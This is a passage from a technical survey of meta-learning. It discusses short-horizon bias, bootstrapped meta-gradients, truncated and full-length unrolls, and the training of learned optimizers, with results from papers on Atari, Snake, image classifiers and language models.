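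There is better evidence that the horizon has to shrink. On MNIST, Osband compared a shrinking horizon with constant and growing ones of the same average length, and only the shrinking one gave a consistent gain. On ResNet-50, fixed horizons of 10 or more matched cross-entropy, and those of 3 or less did substantially worse. The advantage also grew when Osband deliberately mislabeled training images, from 3.3 points with 10 percent of the labels wrong to 7.3 points with half wrong. This is consistent with the explanation, since a network that has learned the true classes should stop fitting the false labels.

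The formula includes the horizon, but it assumes a particular path of learning and still requires a choice of $\kappa$. Osband chose $\kappa=3$ by the final accuracy of full-length runs, so this one meta-parameter was evaluated over the full horizon. That accuracy was measured on the test images, which makes the result look somewhat better than it should. With $\kappa=1$, the gain at a constant step size fell to 1.5 points on ResNet-50, and a vision transformer did 0.3 points worse than with cross-entropy.

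Short runs would have helped little in choosing $\kappa$. On ResNet-50 with $\kappa=3$, $H_t$ starts at about 450, and the loss is practically cross-entropy until the last few percent of training, when the whole gain appears. Halfway through, $H_t$ would still be about 75 with $\kappa=1$ and 7,500 with $\kappa=100$. An outer loop that scored the runs at that point could not have distinguished either setting from ordinary cross-entropy.

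## Bootstrapped meta-gradients and the bias–variance trade-off

A rule learned through five updates may do badly because it was scored over too short a horizon or because its meta-gradient was noisy. Researchers have separated these two problems more clearly in agents that tune a few of their own settings while they train. A longer horizon makes the meta-gradient less biased but noisier. Bootstrapped meta-learning tries to extend the horizon without differentiating through more updates.

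### Tuning an agent's discount factor

Xu, van Hasselt and Silver (2018), in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, let an outer loop tune two numbers that define the return an agent learns to increase:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma(1-\lambda)\,v(S_{t+1}) + \gamma\lambda\, G_{t+1}.$$

Here $R$ is the reward, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $v(S)$ is the agent's estimate of the reward still to come from state $S$. The second number, $\lambda$, sets how much the agent relies on observed rewards instead of its estimates.

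After each update, the outer loop scores the new policy on different experience and adjusts $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ by meta-gradient. The score uses fixed reference values, $\gamma'$ and $\lambda'$, because otherwise the outer loop could raise the score just by changing how it counts rewards.

On 57 Atari games, with $\gamma'=0.995$, tuning both $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ raised the median score from 211.9 to 292.9 percent of human performance. Tuning $\lambda$ alone barely helped, while tuning $\gamma$ alone gave 267.9 percent. That gain disappeared when the agent's networks did not receive the current $\gamma$ as an input, with the score falling to 183 percent. Changing $\gamma$ does immediate harm because it makes the old value estimates inaccurate.

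A reference discount of 0.995 gives substantial weight to rewards over about 200 steps of a game, but the outer loop still optimizes only one training update ahead. Xu and colleagues also describe a running sum that would include the influence of older updates. In the Atari experiments they set its decay factor to zero, a choice they call greedy, so only the latest update counts.

The problem is easiest to see with the entropy bonus, another common setting, which rewards an agent for varying its actions. Like the exploration bonus in Random ABC, it hurts performance before it helps, so a score taken after one update misses most of the benefit.

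According to *A Theoretical Understanding of Gradient Bias in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021), work on tuning agents during a single lifetime usually makes one inner update before each meta-update. *Discovery of Useful Questions as Auxiliary Tasks* (2019) calls a score myopic if it is measured after one update and non-myopic if it is measured after several. The term "non-myopic" overstates how far ahead such a score looks, because several updates are still very few in a run of many thousands.

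### Looking several updates ahead

*One Step at a Time* (Bonnet, Caron et al., 2021) tested longer lookaheads on Snake, a game in which a snake grows with each fruit it eats and must avoid its own body. The outer loop tuned $\gamma$, $\lambda$, the entropy bonus and the weight on value prediction. At each point in training, it simulated several updates, computed the meta-gradient through all of them, and then kept only the first. The agent therefore trained the same way regardless of lookahead, and only the quality of the meta-gradient differed.

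The table shows averages over three runs. The highest possible return is 143. The noise is the standard deviation of the meta-gradient relative to a lookahead of one update.

| Lookahead | Final return | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| None (fixed settings) | 67 | – |
| 1 update | 85 | 1.0 |
| 3 updates | 114 | 4.6 |
| 5 updates | 97 | 8.6 |
| 10 updates | 86 | 23.5 |
| Mix of 1 to 3 | 115 | 1.7 |
| Mix of 1 to 5 | 113 | 2.6 |

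Looking three updates ahead worked better than looking one ahead, but looking ten ahead was no better than one. The ten-update meta-gradient is noisier partly because it sums ten terms, which increases its overall scale. But even if its useful part also grew tenfold, its relative noise would still be more than twice that of a one-update gradient. Bonnet and colleagues suspect that the extra noise comes from long products of second derivatives, which can amplify the randomness of each update.

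To test longer lookaheads without the noise, Bonnet and colleagues used a much smaller problem. An agent passes through ten states and predicts the total reward. Half of the states give a reward of 0.1, and the other half give random rewards that average zero. The outer loop tunes a separate discount factor for each state, and should learn to ignore the random rewards. When they averaged 256 meta-gradients per outer update, longer lookaheads led to faster learning and more accurate predictions. The poor results at ten updates on Snake therefore probably came from noise.

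They also measured bias on this problem, and it fell as the lookahead grew. Their reference was a 40-update meta-gradient, because the full horizon required too much computation. That reference also misses any effect that appears only after 40 updates, so these figures may understate short-horizon bias.

One remedy is to average the meta-gradients for every lookahead up to $n$, giving shorter lookaheads more weight. For $n=3$, the weights are about 47, 32 and 21 percent. On Snake, this kept the return at its best level and cut the noise from 4.6 to 1.7. The average lookahead is less than two updates, however, so the method makes better use of a short horizon without extending it.

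### Bias from the data an agent collects

Most meta-gradients are biased even without truncation, because they omit the terms for a learning rule's effect on the data the agent collects. Vuorio and colleagues tested these terms, called the sampling correction, on a bandit problem in which an agent learns which of 30 options gives the most reward. The outer loop tuned one learning rate for the early updates and another for the later ones. The learning rates converged to a local optimum when the meta-gradients included the correction, but moved away from it when they didn't, even without truncation.

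They then varied the number of updates in the window and varied the weight on the correction from zero to one. A window could fall anywhere in the agent's life, and the outer loop scored only the returns inside it, so the window truncated both the score and the gradient. The reference was a precise numerical estimate of the gradient over the whole life, which tests truncation better than the 40-update reference Bonnet and colleagues used.

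Bias tended to fall as windows got longer, though perhaps not with every increase in length. The correction also reduced bias on average, but sometimes increased it when windows were truncated, because truncation distorts the correction terms.

Variance grew quickly with both the window length and the weight on the correction. It was several orders of magnitude higher for the fully corrected, untruncated gradient than for the uncorrected one-update gradient. The one-update gradient was about a tenth as large as the true one, which would account for a factor of roughly 100 in that gap. A larger inner batch makes the correction noisier because the correction sums terms over every sample in the batch. Overall, lengthening the window improved accuracy more for a given increase in variance than raising the weight on the correction did.

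ES needs no such correction because it does not differentiate through the data or the updates. In the bandit problem, ES had lower variance than the unbiased meta-gradient. That problem suits ES because it has only two meta-parameters, and ES needs more samples as the number of meta-parameters grows. When Vuorio and colleagues trained a small network to set an entropy bonus in a grid world, ES learned quickly but then lost its gains. Window length largely determined which solution the meta-gradients reached. The correction seemed to help with shorter windows but made learning very slow with longer ones.

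A recent comparison measures the error caused only by truncating the gradient. In *DRILL*, Kang, Luo and colleagues (2026) train a world model, a network that predicts video so that a robot's policy can practice on the predictions. The meta-parameters are the world model's weights rather than a loss or a step size. The outer loop scores the policy in a simulator after one update on the predicted experience, and truncates the derivative through that update to two steps.

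On two problems small enough to compute the exact gradient, its cosine similarity with the truncated gradient was 0.74 and 0.71, or angles of about 42 and 45 degrees. A small step along the truncated gradient would therefore give a little over 70 percent of the improvement from an equally long step along the exact one. In much larger experiments, the method raised robots' average success rate by 13.1 percentage points over a method whose world model learned only to predict pixels. An imperfect meta-gradient can thus be useful, but even the exact one here is based on the policy's performance after a single update. Kang and colleagues' convergence theorem also assumes that the truncation error shrinks geometrically with each extra step, and they warn that this assumption fails when old influences do not fade.

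### Matching a later version of the learner

Flennerhag, Schroecker and colleagues (2021), in *Bootstrapped Meta-Learning*, change the meta-objective instead of the gradient estimator. Each outer update has three stages:

1. The learner makes $K$ updates with the current rule and reaches $\theta_K$.
2. It continues for $L$ more updates to produce a target $\tilde\theta$. The first $L-1$ use the current rule, and the last is an ordinary gradient step on the designer's own score $J$.
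3. The outer loop adjusts the rule so that $K$ updates would bring the learner closer to the target.

In symbols,

$$\tilde\theta = \theta_{K+L-1} - \alpha\nabla J(\theta_{K+L-1}), \qquad \eta' = \eta - \beta\,\nabla_\eta\, D\big(\tilde\theta,\ \theta_K(\eta)\big).$$

Because $\tilde\theta$ is held constant, the gradient passes through the first $K$ updates but none of the $L$ that follow. The term "bootstrapping" comes from reinforcement learning, where it means learning an estimate from one's own later estimates. The ordinary meta-gradient is the special case in which the target is half a gradient step beyond $\theta_K$ and $D$ is the squared distance between weights.

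The matching function $D$ defines how closeness is measured. The difference between two networks' weights can be a poor measure of how differently they behave, so for reinforcement learning Flennerhag and colleagues mostly use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies, which measures how much their action probabilities differ. This makes the size of the meta-gradient depend less on the curvature of $J$, and any benefit from that is separate from the benefit of a longer horizon.

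### What the improvement guarantee covers

Flennerhag and colleagues prove that a bootstrapped update can improve the learner's score. The theorem assumes exact expectations with no sampling noise, small step sizes $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and a differentiable, convex matching function whose minimum is zero. With $g=\nabla J(\theta_K)$ and $M=\frac{d\theta_K}{d\eta}\big(\frac{d\theta_K}{d\eta}\big)^{\!\top}$, the change in $J(\theta_K)$ is approximately

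$$\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\Big[D\big(\tilde\theta,\ \theta_K-\alpha M g\big) - D\big(\tilde\theta,\ \theta_K\big)\Big].$$

An ordinary meta-gradient step would move the learner to $\theta_K-\alpha Mg$. The score improves if this point is closer to the target than $\theta_K$ is, that is, if the bootstrapped and ordinary meta-gradients point less than 90 degrees apart. Many targets meet this condition. For one particular target, with squared distance as the matching function, the improvement is at least as large as an ordinary meta-gradient would give.

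The guarantee applies to the truncated score, measured after $K$ updates. A target that gives a worse result at update $K$ but a better one later can fail the condition, even though such targets are the reason to look further ahead. The theorem shows that bootstrapping can be a sound way to improve the short-horizon score, but examples and experiments are needed to determine whether it also reduces short-horizon bias.

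### Why a later target can help

The noisy quadratic shows how a later target can help. Take $K=1$, use squared distance between weights as the matching function, and give all of the target's updates the learner's current step size $\alpha$ and a fresh mini-batch. Averaging over the noise, the outer loop settles at

$$\alpha = \frac{\sum_i h_i\,w_i\,A_i}{\sum_i h_i^2\,w_i\,(A_i+\sigma_i^2)}, \qquad w_i = 1-(1-\alpha h_i)^L .$$

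The weight $w_i$ is the fraction of the average error in direction $i$ that the target's $L$ further updates remove. With $L=1$, it equals $\alpha h_i$, and the formula reduces to the greedy step size. As $L$ grows, $w_i$ soon approaches its limit of 1 in a steep direction but keeps growing in a flat one, so the flat direction gains influence on the step size.

In the two-direction example, the first step size is 0.51 with $L=1$, 0.53 with $L=10$ and 0.96 with $L=100$. The best constant step size for 1,000 updates was 1.07, so a target 100 updates ahead almost removes the bias, even though the gradient passes through only one update. Targets further ahead can make the step size too large. It is about 1.5 with $L=150$, and with $L=200$ the outer loop pushes it past 2, where the steep direction becomes unstable.

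### A grid world whose rewards flip

Flennerhag and colleagues first tested the method in a 5-by-5 grid with two colored objects, one giving a reward of 1 and the other −1. The rewards swap every 100,000 steps. The agent has no memory, so after each swap it must act more randomly until it finds the newly rewarding object. A small network takes the agent's recent rewards as input and sets the entropy bonus, and the outer loop trains this network while the agent learns.

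Both ordinary and bootstrapped meta-gradients beat the best fixed entropy bonus, but the ordinary ones worked only when the meta-objective included a reward for randomness. Without that reward, the agent's actions became less and less varied, and it stopped adapting to the swaps. Increasing $K$ brought no clear benefit.

Bootstrapping worked without a reward for randomness, provided the target was far enough ahead. With $K=1$ and $L=1$, the entropy bonus collapsed. With $K=1$ and $L=7$, the outer loop learned to vary the bonus widely over each cycle, and adding a reward for randomness to the target's last update made no significant difference to the total return. Changing $L$ doesn't alter the gradient's path through the updates, so this comparison isolates the effect of a later target quite well. When $K+L$ was too large, the agent adapted less efficiently. For a given $K+L$, a larger $K$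 was always better.

Flennerhag and colleagues conclude from their results with the ordinary meta-gradient that the short-sightedness comes from the objective itself. Noise could also explain why a larger $K$ did not help. Vuorio and colleagues adapted this grid world, averaged each meta-gradient over 50 learners, and found that the number of updates in the window mattered a great deal. They also used longer windows, of 8 to 64 updates, and much more frequent swaps.

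The successful run still had a short horizon. Each update used 16 steps, so there were 6,250 updates between swaps, but the target was only eight updates from the start of the unroll. Eight updates were enough to show that a more varied policy would soon increase reward, but not how the entropy bonus would affect the rest of the cycle.

### How much of the Atari gain came from the horizon

On Atari, Flennerhag and colleagues started from STACX, an agent that tunes its discount factor, loss weights and several other settings by ordinary meta-gradients with $K=1$. They changed only the meta-objective. The table gives approximate median scores on 57 games after 200 million frames, as a percentage of human performance.

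| Meta-objective | Median score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary meta-gradient (STACX) | 350% |
| Bootstrapped, $L=1$, matching policies | 500% |
| Bootstrapped, $L=1$, matching policies and values | 520% |
| Bootstrapped, $L=4$, matching policies and values | 610% |

Flennerhag and colleagues attribute about 70 percent of the improvement to changes made before they increased the horizon $L$: 45 percent to a better optimizer for the target's update and 25 percent to the matching function. Increasing $L$ added the other 30 percent. When they set $L=4$, they also lowered the limit on gradient size to prevent crashes, which could account for a small part of that last gain. On Ms. Pac-Man, where they tested several values of $L$, the score rose with each increase.

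The extra target updates use stored experience. Giving the $L=1$ version as much stored experience as the $L=4$ version, to test whether extra data alone helped, made its results worse. Each target update also needed a different sample, because reusing one let the target overfit to it, much as Wu and colleagues' lookahead on a single mini-batch made large step sizes look good.

Raising $K$ from 1 to 2 generally lowered the scores. This comparison is less controlled because the second update also changed the agent, using only stored experience, whereas the target's updates affect only the meta-gradient. For a horizon of four updates, bootstrapping also ran about twice as fast as differentiating through all four.

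### When the current rule sets a poor target

All but one of the target's updates use the current rule, so the target reproduces that rule's faults. In the two-direction example, 100 updates with a step size of 1 remove about 10 percent of the error in the flat direction, but with a step size of 0.02, where the greedy schedule ended up, they remove only 0.2 percent. A target computed with the smaller step size therefore gives little indication that faster progress is possible. If $L=10$, the outer loop raises the collapsed step size only to about 0.022. If $L=100$, the step size recovers to about 0.95, because even slow progress in the flat direction eventually outweighs the noise.

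Recovery is possible here because a step size changes how fast the learner moves but not where it is heading. *Meta-Gradients in Non-Stationary Environments* (2022) describes bootstrapping as encouraging the learner to reach the target policy in fewer updates. But a learned loss, a learned reward or an entropy bonus also changes where the learner is heading, so reaching the target sooner is useful only if the target is good.

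Flennerhag and colleagues saw this happen when they used the learned rule for all $L$ updates, with no final step on the true objective. In the grid world, a larger entropy bonus produced a more random target, and matching that target required an even larger bonus. The bonus rose to its maximum, and performance collapsed. Leaving out the final step also destabilized learning on Ms. Pac-Man. That step prevents the feedback loop, but it is only one update, and it starts from the parameters the learned rule has produced.

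The final step also cannot supply information that the agent never gathered. In another grid-world experiment, Flennerhag and colleagues tuned how often an agent acts at random by comparing its preferred actions with those of a version trained for $L$ more updates. The outer loop increases random action when the two differ and reduces it toward zero when they agree. This worked well when the rewards swapped, because the agent soon ran into the changed rewards and its preferences shifted. If an agent has settled on a poor option and never tries the better one, its preferences would not shift in this way. In Random ABC, for example, an agent that always goes to object C would still prefer C after $L$ more updates, so the outer loop would remove any remaining exploration.

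A larger $L$ helps only if the agent discovers something better during those updates. A lifetime value function has a related weakness because it also learns from what agents have already experienced. But it can learn from many complete lifetimes, including those of agents that happened to explore, while a bootstrapped target comes from a few more updates of one learner.

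## Longer unrolls and full-length meta-gradients

Bootstrapped targets extend an outer loop's horizon without requiring differentiation through more updates. The direct alternative is to lengthen the unroll. Once $K$ reaches $T$, neither the score nor the gradient is truncated. Memory and computing time limit the unroll's length, as does the derivative, which can become too large and erratic over a long run to be useful.

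### What each extra update costs

Reverse differentiation, the standard method, needs memory proportional to $K$. Checkpointing reduces this by storing only some of the learner's states and recomputing the rest. For a run of 10,000 updates, it can store 100 evenly spaced states plus the 100 in the segment being differentiated, at about twice the computing time. Forward differentiation, which Wu and colleagues used, stores no past states, but its computation grows with the number of meta-parameters, so it is practical for a step size and momentum but not for a learned loss with thousands of weights.

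A longer unroll also leaves fewer outer updates for the same amount of computation. Shaban and colleagues measured this trade-off on one-shot classification of handwritten characters, with inner runs of 50 updates. Differentiating through all 50 took 2.2 seconds per outer update and gave 95.8 percent accuracy after 5,000 outer updates. Differentiating through only the last one gave a cruder gradient but took 0.4 seconds. It reached a higher accuracy, 97.7 percent, because it allowed more outer updates, with 15,000 completed in little more than half the total time.

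### When old influence fades

Take one direction of the noisy quadratic, where each update gives $\theta_t=(1-\alpha h)\theta_{t-1}+\alpha h c_t$. Suppose the outer loop changes the step size only at update $t$, and call that step size $\alpha_t$. The change shifts $\theta_t$ in proportion to the gradient at that update, and each later update multiplies the shift by $(1-\alpha h)$. At the end of the run,

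$$\frac{d\theta_T}{d\alpha_t} = -h\,(\theta_{t-1}-c_t)\,(1-\alpha h)^{T-t}.$$

The table shows how large an influence of size 1 is after 100 and 1,000 more updates.

| $\alpha h$ | Factor per update | After 100 updates | After 1,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.00003 | practically 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.1 | −1.1 | 14,000 | $2\times10^{41}$ |
| −0.01 | 1.01 | 2.7 | 21,000 |

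Influence fades when $\alpha h$ is between 0 and 2. In a flat direction it fades slowly, lasting for roughly $1/(\alpha h)$ updates. It grows exponentially if $\alpha h$ exceeds 2, or if the loss curves downward, which makes $h$ negative. The curvature of a network's loss changes during training, so the meta-gradient contains long products of factors, some smaller than 1 in magnitude and some larger. If the larger factors outweigh the smaller ones in even one direction, the whole meta-gradient can explode.

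Truncating the gradient is therefore harmless if $K$ is several times $1/(\alpha h)$ in every direction that matters for the final score. The two-direction example fails this test. With $\alpha=1$, the steep direction forgets everything at each update, while the flat one remembers for about 1,000 updates. Suppose the outer loop runs all 1,000 updates and scores the final loss, but differentiates through only the last $K$. The constant step size then settles at these values:

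| Updates in the gradient, $K$ | Step size | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.03 | 4.70 |
| 50 | 0.23 | 3.24 |
| 100 | 0.44 | 2.20 |
| 500 | 0.90 | 1.24 |
| 1,000 | 1.07 | 1.16 |

The steps are too small even though the score covers the full horizon. With $K=50$, the result is worse than when the outer loop scored each run after 50 updates, which gave a step size of 0.55 and a final loss of 1.85. Large steps gain less over the last 50 updates than over the first 50 because the flat direction has less loss left to remove by the end of a run.

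### What the error bound requires

Shaban and colleagues' error bound, which is proportional to $(1-\gamma a)^K/(\gamma a)$, extends this argument to any number of directions. It assumes gradient descent on a twice-differentiable inner loss, with curvature of at least $a$ in every direction and a step size $\gamma$ of at most $1/b$, where $b$ is the largest curvature. The full bound is the fraction multiplied by the size of $\nabla J(\theta_T)$ and by the largest direct effect of the meta-parameters on any omitted update. Each omitted term passes through the last $K$ updates, and each of those multiplies its size by at most $1-\gamma a$. Before this shrinkage, the sizes of the terms add up to no more than a geometric series with sum $1/(\gamma a)$.

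The bound becomes very weak if the loss curves upward only near the end of training. Each earlier update might then double an influence, so Shaban and colleagues replace the fraction with $2^{T-K+1}(1-\gamma a)^K$. Even in the very favorable case of $\gamma a=0.5$, this falls below 1 only when $K$ is more than about half of $T$. The bound also restricts the step size to at most half of the largest stable value, whereas networks that train at a constant step size tend to drift toward the edge of stability.

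In the character experiment, the error shrank exponentially with $K$ only when the inner loss included a penalty that pulled the weights toward fixed values, so the curvature condition matters in practice.

The same paper proves a stronger result for problems without noise. Under further conditions, an outer loop that differentiates through only the last update can still converge to a point where the exact meta-gradient is zero. One condition is that, near the end of training, the meta-parameters can directly move the learner's weights in every direction. This requires at least as many meta-parameters as weights, so a single step size for a whole network cannot meet the condition.

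Shaban and colleagues' experiment with mislabeled digits does not meet the condition either. Half of the 5,000 training images had wrong labels, and the outer loop used a correctly labeled validation set to learn how much each image should count. It therefore had 5,000 meta-parameters, for a classifier with 7,850 weights. Inner runs lasted 100 updates. Test accuracy was 87.5 percent with $K=1$, 88.1 percent with $K=5$ and 88.3 percent with the full gradient. The truncated versions did not quite reach a point where the exact meta-gradient vanished, but they lost very little accuracy. Truncation probably does more harm when the outer loop learns a step size. Changing how much an image counts moves the minimum that training approaches, so it still directly affects the last updates, while the direct effect of a step size fades as the gradient goes to zero.

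### When the exact gradient is useless

When Metz and colleagues trained learned optimizers, short segments gave strongly biased gradients, as in their test with Adam's step size, and long segments gave exploding gradients.

They illustrate the explosion with a single weight $w$ and the loss $(w-4)(w-3)w^2$, which has a minimum at 0 and a lower one near 3.5. Training starts at $-1.2$. With little momentum, the weight settles at 0. With somewhat more, it rolls on to the lower minimum, and with more still it swings back and forth before settling. The loss after a few updates is a smooth function of the momentum, but after many updates it has near-vertical cliffs where a tiny change in momentum changes which minimum the weight reaches. The derivative is enormous on a cliff, and elsewhere it doesn't indicate that a cliff is near.

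Real networks behave similarly. Metz and colleagues repeatedly trained a small network with Adam, using the same random draws and unusually large step sizes that differed by at most about 1 percent. Within 40 updates, the weights from the different runs were far apart. An exploding meta-gradient can thus be exactly correct and still give no useful information about the effect of any reasonably sized change to the meta-parameters.

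Their remedy begins by smoothing the meta-objective. Instead of $F(\eta)$, the outer loop minimizes its average over random perturbations of the meta-parameters,

$$\tilde F(\eta)=\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\left[F(\eta+\epsilon)\right],\qquad \epsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I),$$

which turns cliffs into slopes. Two estimators give the gradient of this average without bias. One backpropagates through the perturbed run, and the other, evolution strategies (ES), needs only the score:

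$$g_{\text{bp}}=\nabla F(\eta+\epsilon),\qquad g_{\text{ES}}=\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma^2}\,F(\eta+\epsilon).$$

Backpropagation is more precise when the surface is smooth, but its variance explodes along with the derivatives. ES depends on the height of a cliff rather than its steepness, so its variance stays roughly constant. The outer loop combines the two, weighting each by the inverse of its estimated variance $v$:

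$$g=\frac{g_{\text{bp}}/v_{\text{bp}}+g_{\text{ES}}/v_{\text{ES}}}{1/v_{\text{bp}}+1/v_{\text{ES}}}.$$

The weights in the combined gradient adjust automatically as the variances of the two estimates change. At the start of outer training, the variance of the backpropagation gradient was about five orders of magnitude lower than that of ES. By the end it was about twenty orders of magnitude higher, so the combined gradient was effectively pure ES.

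The learned optimizer, a network of about 1,000 parameters, trained small convolutional networks on ten-class image problems for 10,000 updates. On 100 problems with classes it had not seen, its loss averaged over the whole run was usually lower than that of a version of Adam for which Metz and colleagues had tuned eight settings. Using both estimators worked better and more reliably than using either alone. Some runs still did much worse than others, depending on the optimizer's random initial weights.

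Later work on learned optimizers has largely stopped using backpropagated meta-gradients. *Celo2* (2026), for example, cites the noise of backpropagating through long unrolls and uses evolution strategies (ES) instead.

### Differentiating through a whole run

Backpropagation remains attractive for problems with very many meta-parameters, because one backward pass gives the derivative with respect to all of them. In *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning*, Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams (2015) ran training backward, which let them backpropagate through a complete run without storing its states.

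Gradient descent with momentum keeps a velocity $v$ as well as the weights $w$. With momentum $\mu$ and gradient $g_t$ at $w_t$,

$$v_{t+1}=\mu v_t-(1-\mu)g_t,\qquad w_{t+1}=w_t+\alpha v_{t+1}.$$

Given the final weights and velocity, one can subtract $\alpha v_{t+1}$ to recover $w_t$, compute the gradient there, and solve for $v_t$. This fails badly on a real computer because multiplying by $\mu$ discards the last digits of the velocity, and repeatedly dividing by $\mu$ on the way back magnifies the errors. Maclaurin and colleagues therefore stored exactly the information that each multiplication discards. At $\mu=0.9$ this is about 0.15 bits per number per update, which cuts memory use by a factor of about 200.

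They used this method to learn a separate step size for every update, layer and type of parameter in a small digit classifier, for a total of 800 over 100 updates. In the learned schedule, all layers took smaller steps during the last ten updates. The best schedules on the noisy quadratic also end with smaller steps.

Even full-length meta-gradients became uninformative at high step sizes, so Maclaurin and colleagues started with low step sizes and stopped meta-optimization when the meta-gradient began to grow. This precaution is sensible, but it could leave the step size too low without any truncation.

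Ten years later, Engstrom and colleagues computed full-length meta-gradients for much larger models. Their storage scheme, REPLAY, divides a run into $k$ segments and saves the state at the start of each. To go backward, it reruns the last segment, divides it into $k$ smaller segments, and repeats this until it reaches single updates. It then discards those states and moves to the previous segment. For a run of 3,125 updates with $k=5$, REPLAY holds about 25 states at a time and does about six runs' worth of forward training in total. The backward pass takes more computation on top of this, because it differentiates a computation that already contains a backward pass. Training must also be deterministic, or the rerun would not pass through the same states.

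Solving the memory problem was not enough. On standard training setups, the exact meta-gradients often came out infinite. Engstrom and colleagues responded by changing the training so that its result depends smoothly on the meta-parameters, a property they call metasmoothness. To measure it, they train three times, moving the meta-parameters by the same small amount each time. If $\Delta_j$ is the change in weight $j$ between the first and second runs and $\Delta'_j$ the change between the second and third, the measure is

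$$S=\sum_j p_j\,\operatorname{sign}(\Delta_j)\,\operatorname{sign}(\Delta'_j),$$

where $p_j$ is that weight's share of the total movement. A value near 1 means that nearly all the movement continued in the same direction. Wider layers, normalizing before each nonlinearity instead of after it, and scaling down the network's output all raised $S$, usually at a small cost in accuracy. The higher it was, the more the outer loop could change the validation loss by following the meta-gradient.

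Engstrom and colleagues found that settings learned on a smoothed network kept most of their effect on a standard one. They used meta-gradients to alter 1,000 of 40,000 training images so that the images did as much harm as possible. Accuracy fell by about 14 percentage points on the smoothed network and by 10 on the standard one.

Engstrom and colleagues also learned a step-size schedule for an image classifier on CIFAR-10, starting from a constant step size. After 50 outer updates, the schedule performed as well as the best one from a grid search over hundreds of candidates. This shows that an outer loop that differentiates through the whole run can find a good schedule from a poor start. However, grid search can run in parallel, and they advise against using the method to tune only a handful of well-understood settings. They did not run a truncated version for comparison.

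The largest gains came from choosing training data. On DataComp-small, a competition to select images and captions for training a vision model, the method improved on the previous best entry by about as much as that entry had improved on random data. The method also selected examples for fine-tuning Gemma-2B, a 2-billion-parameter language model. Fine-tuning on the selected examples gave 36.7 percent accuracy on a set of reasoning tasks and 42.5 percent on a general-knowledge test, compared with 35.2 and 41.2 percent when using all the data.

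These data-selection gradients, however, cover only the end of training. The outer loop perturbs each example's weight at a single update, number 2,800 of 3,125 on DataComp and 150 updates before the end for Gemma. It uses the effect on the final score to estimate the effect of adding the example throughout training. On DataComp, the derivative passes through only the last tenth of the run. Engstrom and colleagues chose that update because it made training smoother in the meta-parameters. The gradient will undervalue an example that helps early in training and does nothing later.

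*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026), a later paper in the same line of work, also differentiates through segments of the training run instead of the whole run. Researchers therefore still find reasons to shorten the gradient even with the memory problem solved.

### Random horizons and curricula

Learned optimizers need to be trained on the later stages of runs because people will use them for long runs. The usual random run lengths favor short runs, so they include little late training. In *Celo* (2025), run lengths range from 100 to 2,000 updates, and the outer loop processes each run in segments of 50. The average run lasts about 630 updates. About 58 percent of all inner updates come within the first 500 updates of a run, and only 16 percent come after the first 1,000.

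A curriculum instead starts with short segments and lengthens them as the optimizer improves. Metz and colleagues raised the segment length steadily from 50 to 10,000 inner updates over 5,000 outer updates, which takes about half as many inner updates as using segments of 10,000 from the start. The curriculum was essential. Training with fixed segments of 10 or 100 updates converged poorly, and results with segments of 1,000 varied widely.

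Starting with short unrolls makes sense because an untrained optimizer's mistakes accumulate. Late in a long run, the inner network may already have diverged, and its loss is then of little use for improving the optimizer. But a curriculum, like random unroll lengths, still starts every run from new random weights, so it keeps repeating the early steps.

### Resuming from late states

Huang and colleagues avoid this repetition in ELO (Efficient Long-hOrizon learning), published in July 2026. After each inner run, ELO stores the state at which the loss was lowest, just before training stalled or diverged. The next run resumes from the stored state with probability 0.8 and otherwise starts afresh. Each run lasts only 100 to 2,000 updates, but because most runs resume, the optimizer regularly trains on states several thousand updates old. With a resume probability of 0.9, the oldest state reached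 step 91,221. The outer loop estimates the gradient with persistent evolution strategies, and ELO saves the estimator's state along with the network's.

Late states are also where an inexperienced optimizer does worst, so ELO has it imitate an expert first. The expert is a hand-designed optimizer such as Adam or Muon. At every inner update, both propose a change to the weights, $\Delta^E$ from the expert and $\Delta^O$ from the learned optimizer, and the network moves to a weighted average of the two results. The imitation loss compares direction and size separately:

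$$0.7\left(1-\frac{\Delta^E\cdot\Delta^O}{\lVert\Delta^E\rVert\,\lVert\Delta^O\rVert}\right)+0.3\,\Big|\,\lVert\Delta^E\rVert-\lVert\Delta^O\rVert\,\Big|.$$

At first, the expert optimizer makes all the updates and the learned optimizer is trained only to imitate it. The balance shifts steadily until, by the end, the learned optimizer makes all the updates and the outer loop scores it only by the inner network's loss.

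Outer training was tiny by current standards. The inner problems were four image-classification tasks on 8-by-8-pixel images, and the inner network had one hidden layer of 32 units. After 100,000 outer updates, which took less than seven hours on one GPU, Huang and colleagues applied the optimizers to full-size models. They tested small_fc, which computes the update for each weight separately, and Celo2, which also adjusts each weight matrix as a whole, much as Muon does. The table shows ImageNet accuracy after 50,000 updates for ResNet-50 and a vision transformer.

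| Optimizer | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| small_fc, random lengths | 65.3% | 32.1% |
| small_fc, curriculum and imitation | 71.9% | 67.7% |
| small_fc, ELO | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Celo2, random lengths | 75.8% | 75.9% |
| Celo2, ELO | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| AdamW (a variant of Adam) | 75.8% | 74.0% |

ELO helped the weaker design a great deal but the stronger one only a little. A better design apparently works on long runs even if its outer training mostly used short ones.

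On language models, Celo2 trained with ELO reached the lowest validation loss on GPT-2 models of 30 million and 124 million parameters, ahead of well-tuned AdamW and Muon, even though it had imitated Muon early in its own training. On a model with 1.3 billion parameters, Muon did better, although ELO still clearly improved on ordinary Celo2. All three runs lasted between 18,000 and 20,000 updates, so a longer horizon cannot explain the worse result on the largest model. Huang and colleagues say their optimizers carry over to larger models less well than hand-designed ones do, and they attribute this to the small scale of the outer training.

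Two features of these tests favor the learned optimizers. All methods used a cosine schedule and a tuned learning rate, so the learned optimizer did not have to time the final decay, a decision that short horizons are known to spoil. Huang and colleagues also chose the resume probability of 0.8 by its validation loss on the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, one of the models on which they report success. A test with shorter runs of 10,000 updates had favored 0.1. The two tests used different tasks too, but their disagreement suggests that people who design outer loops can also choose a setting on too short a run.

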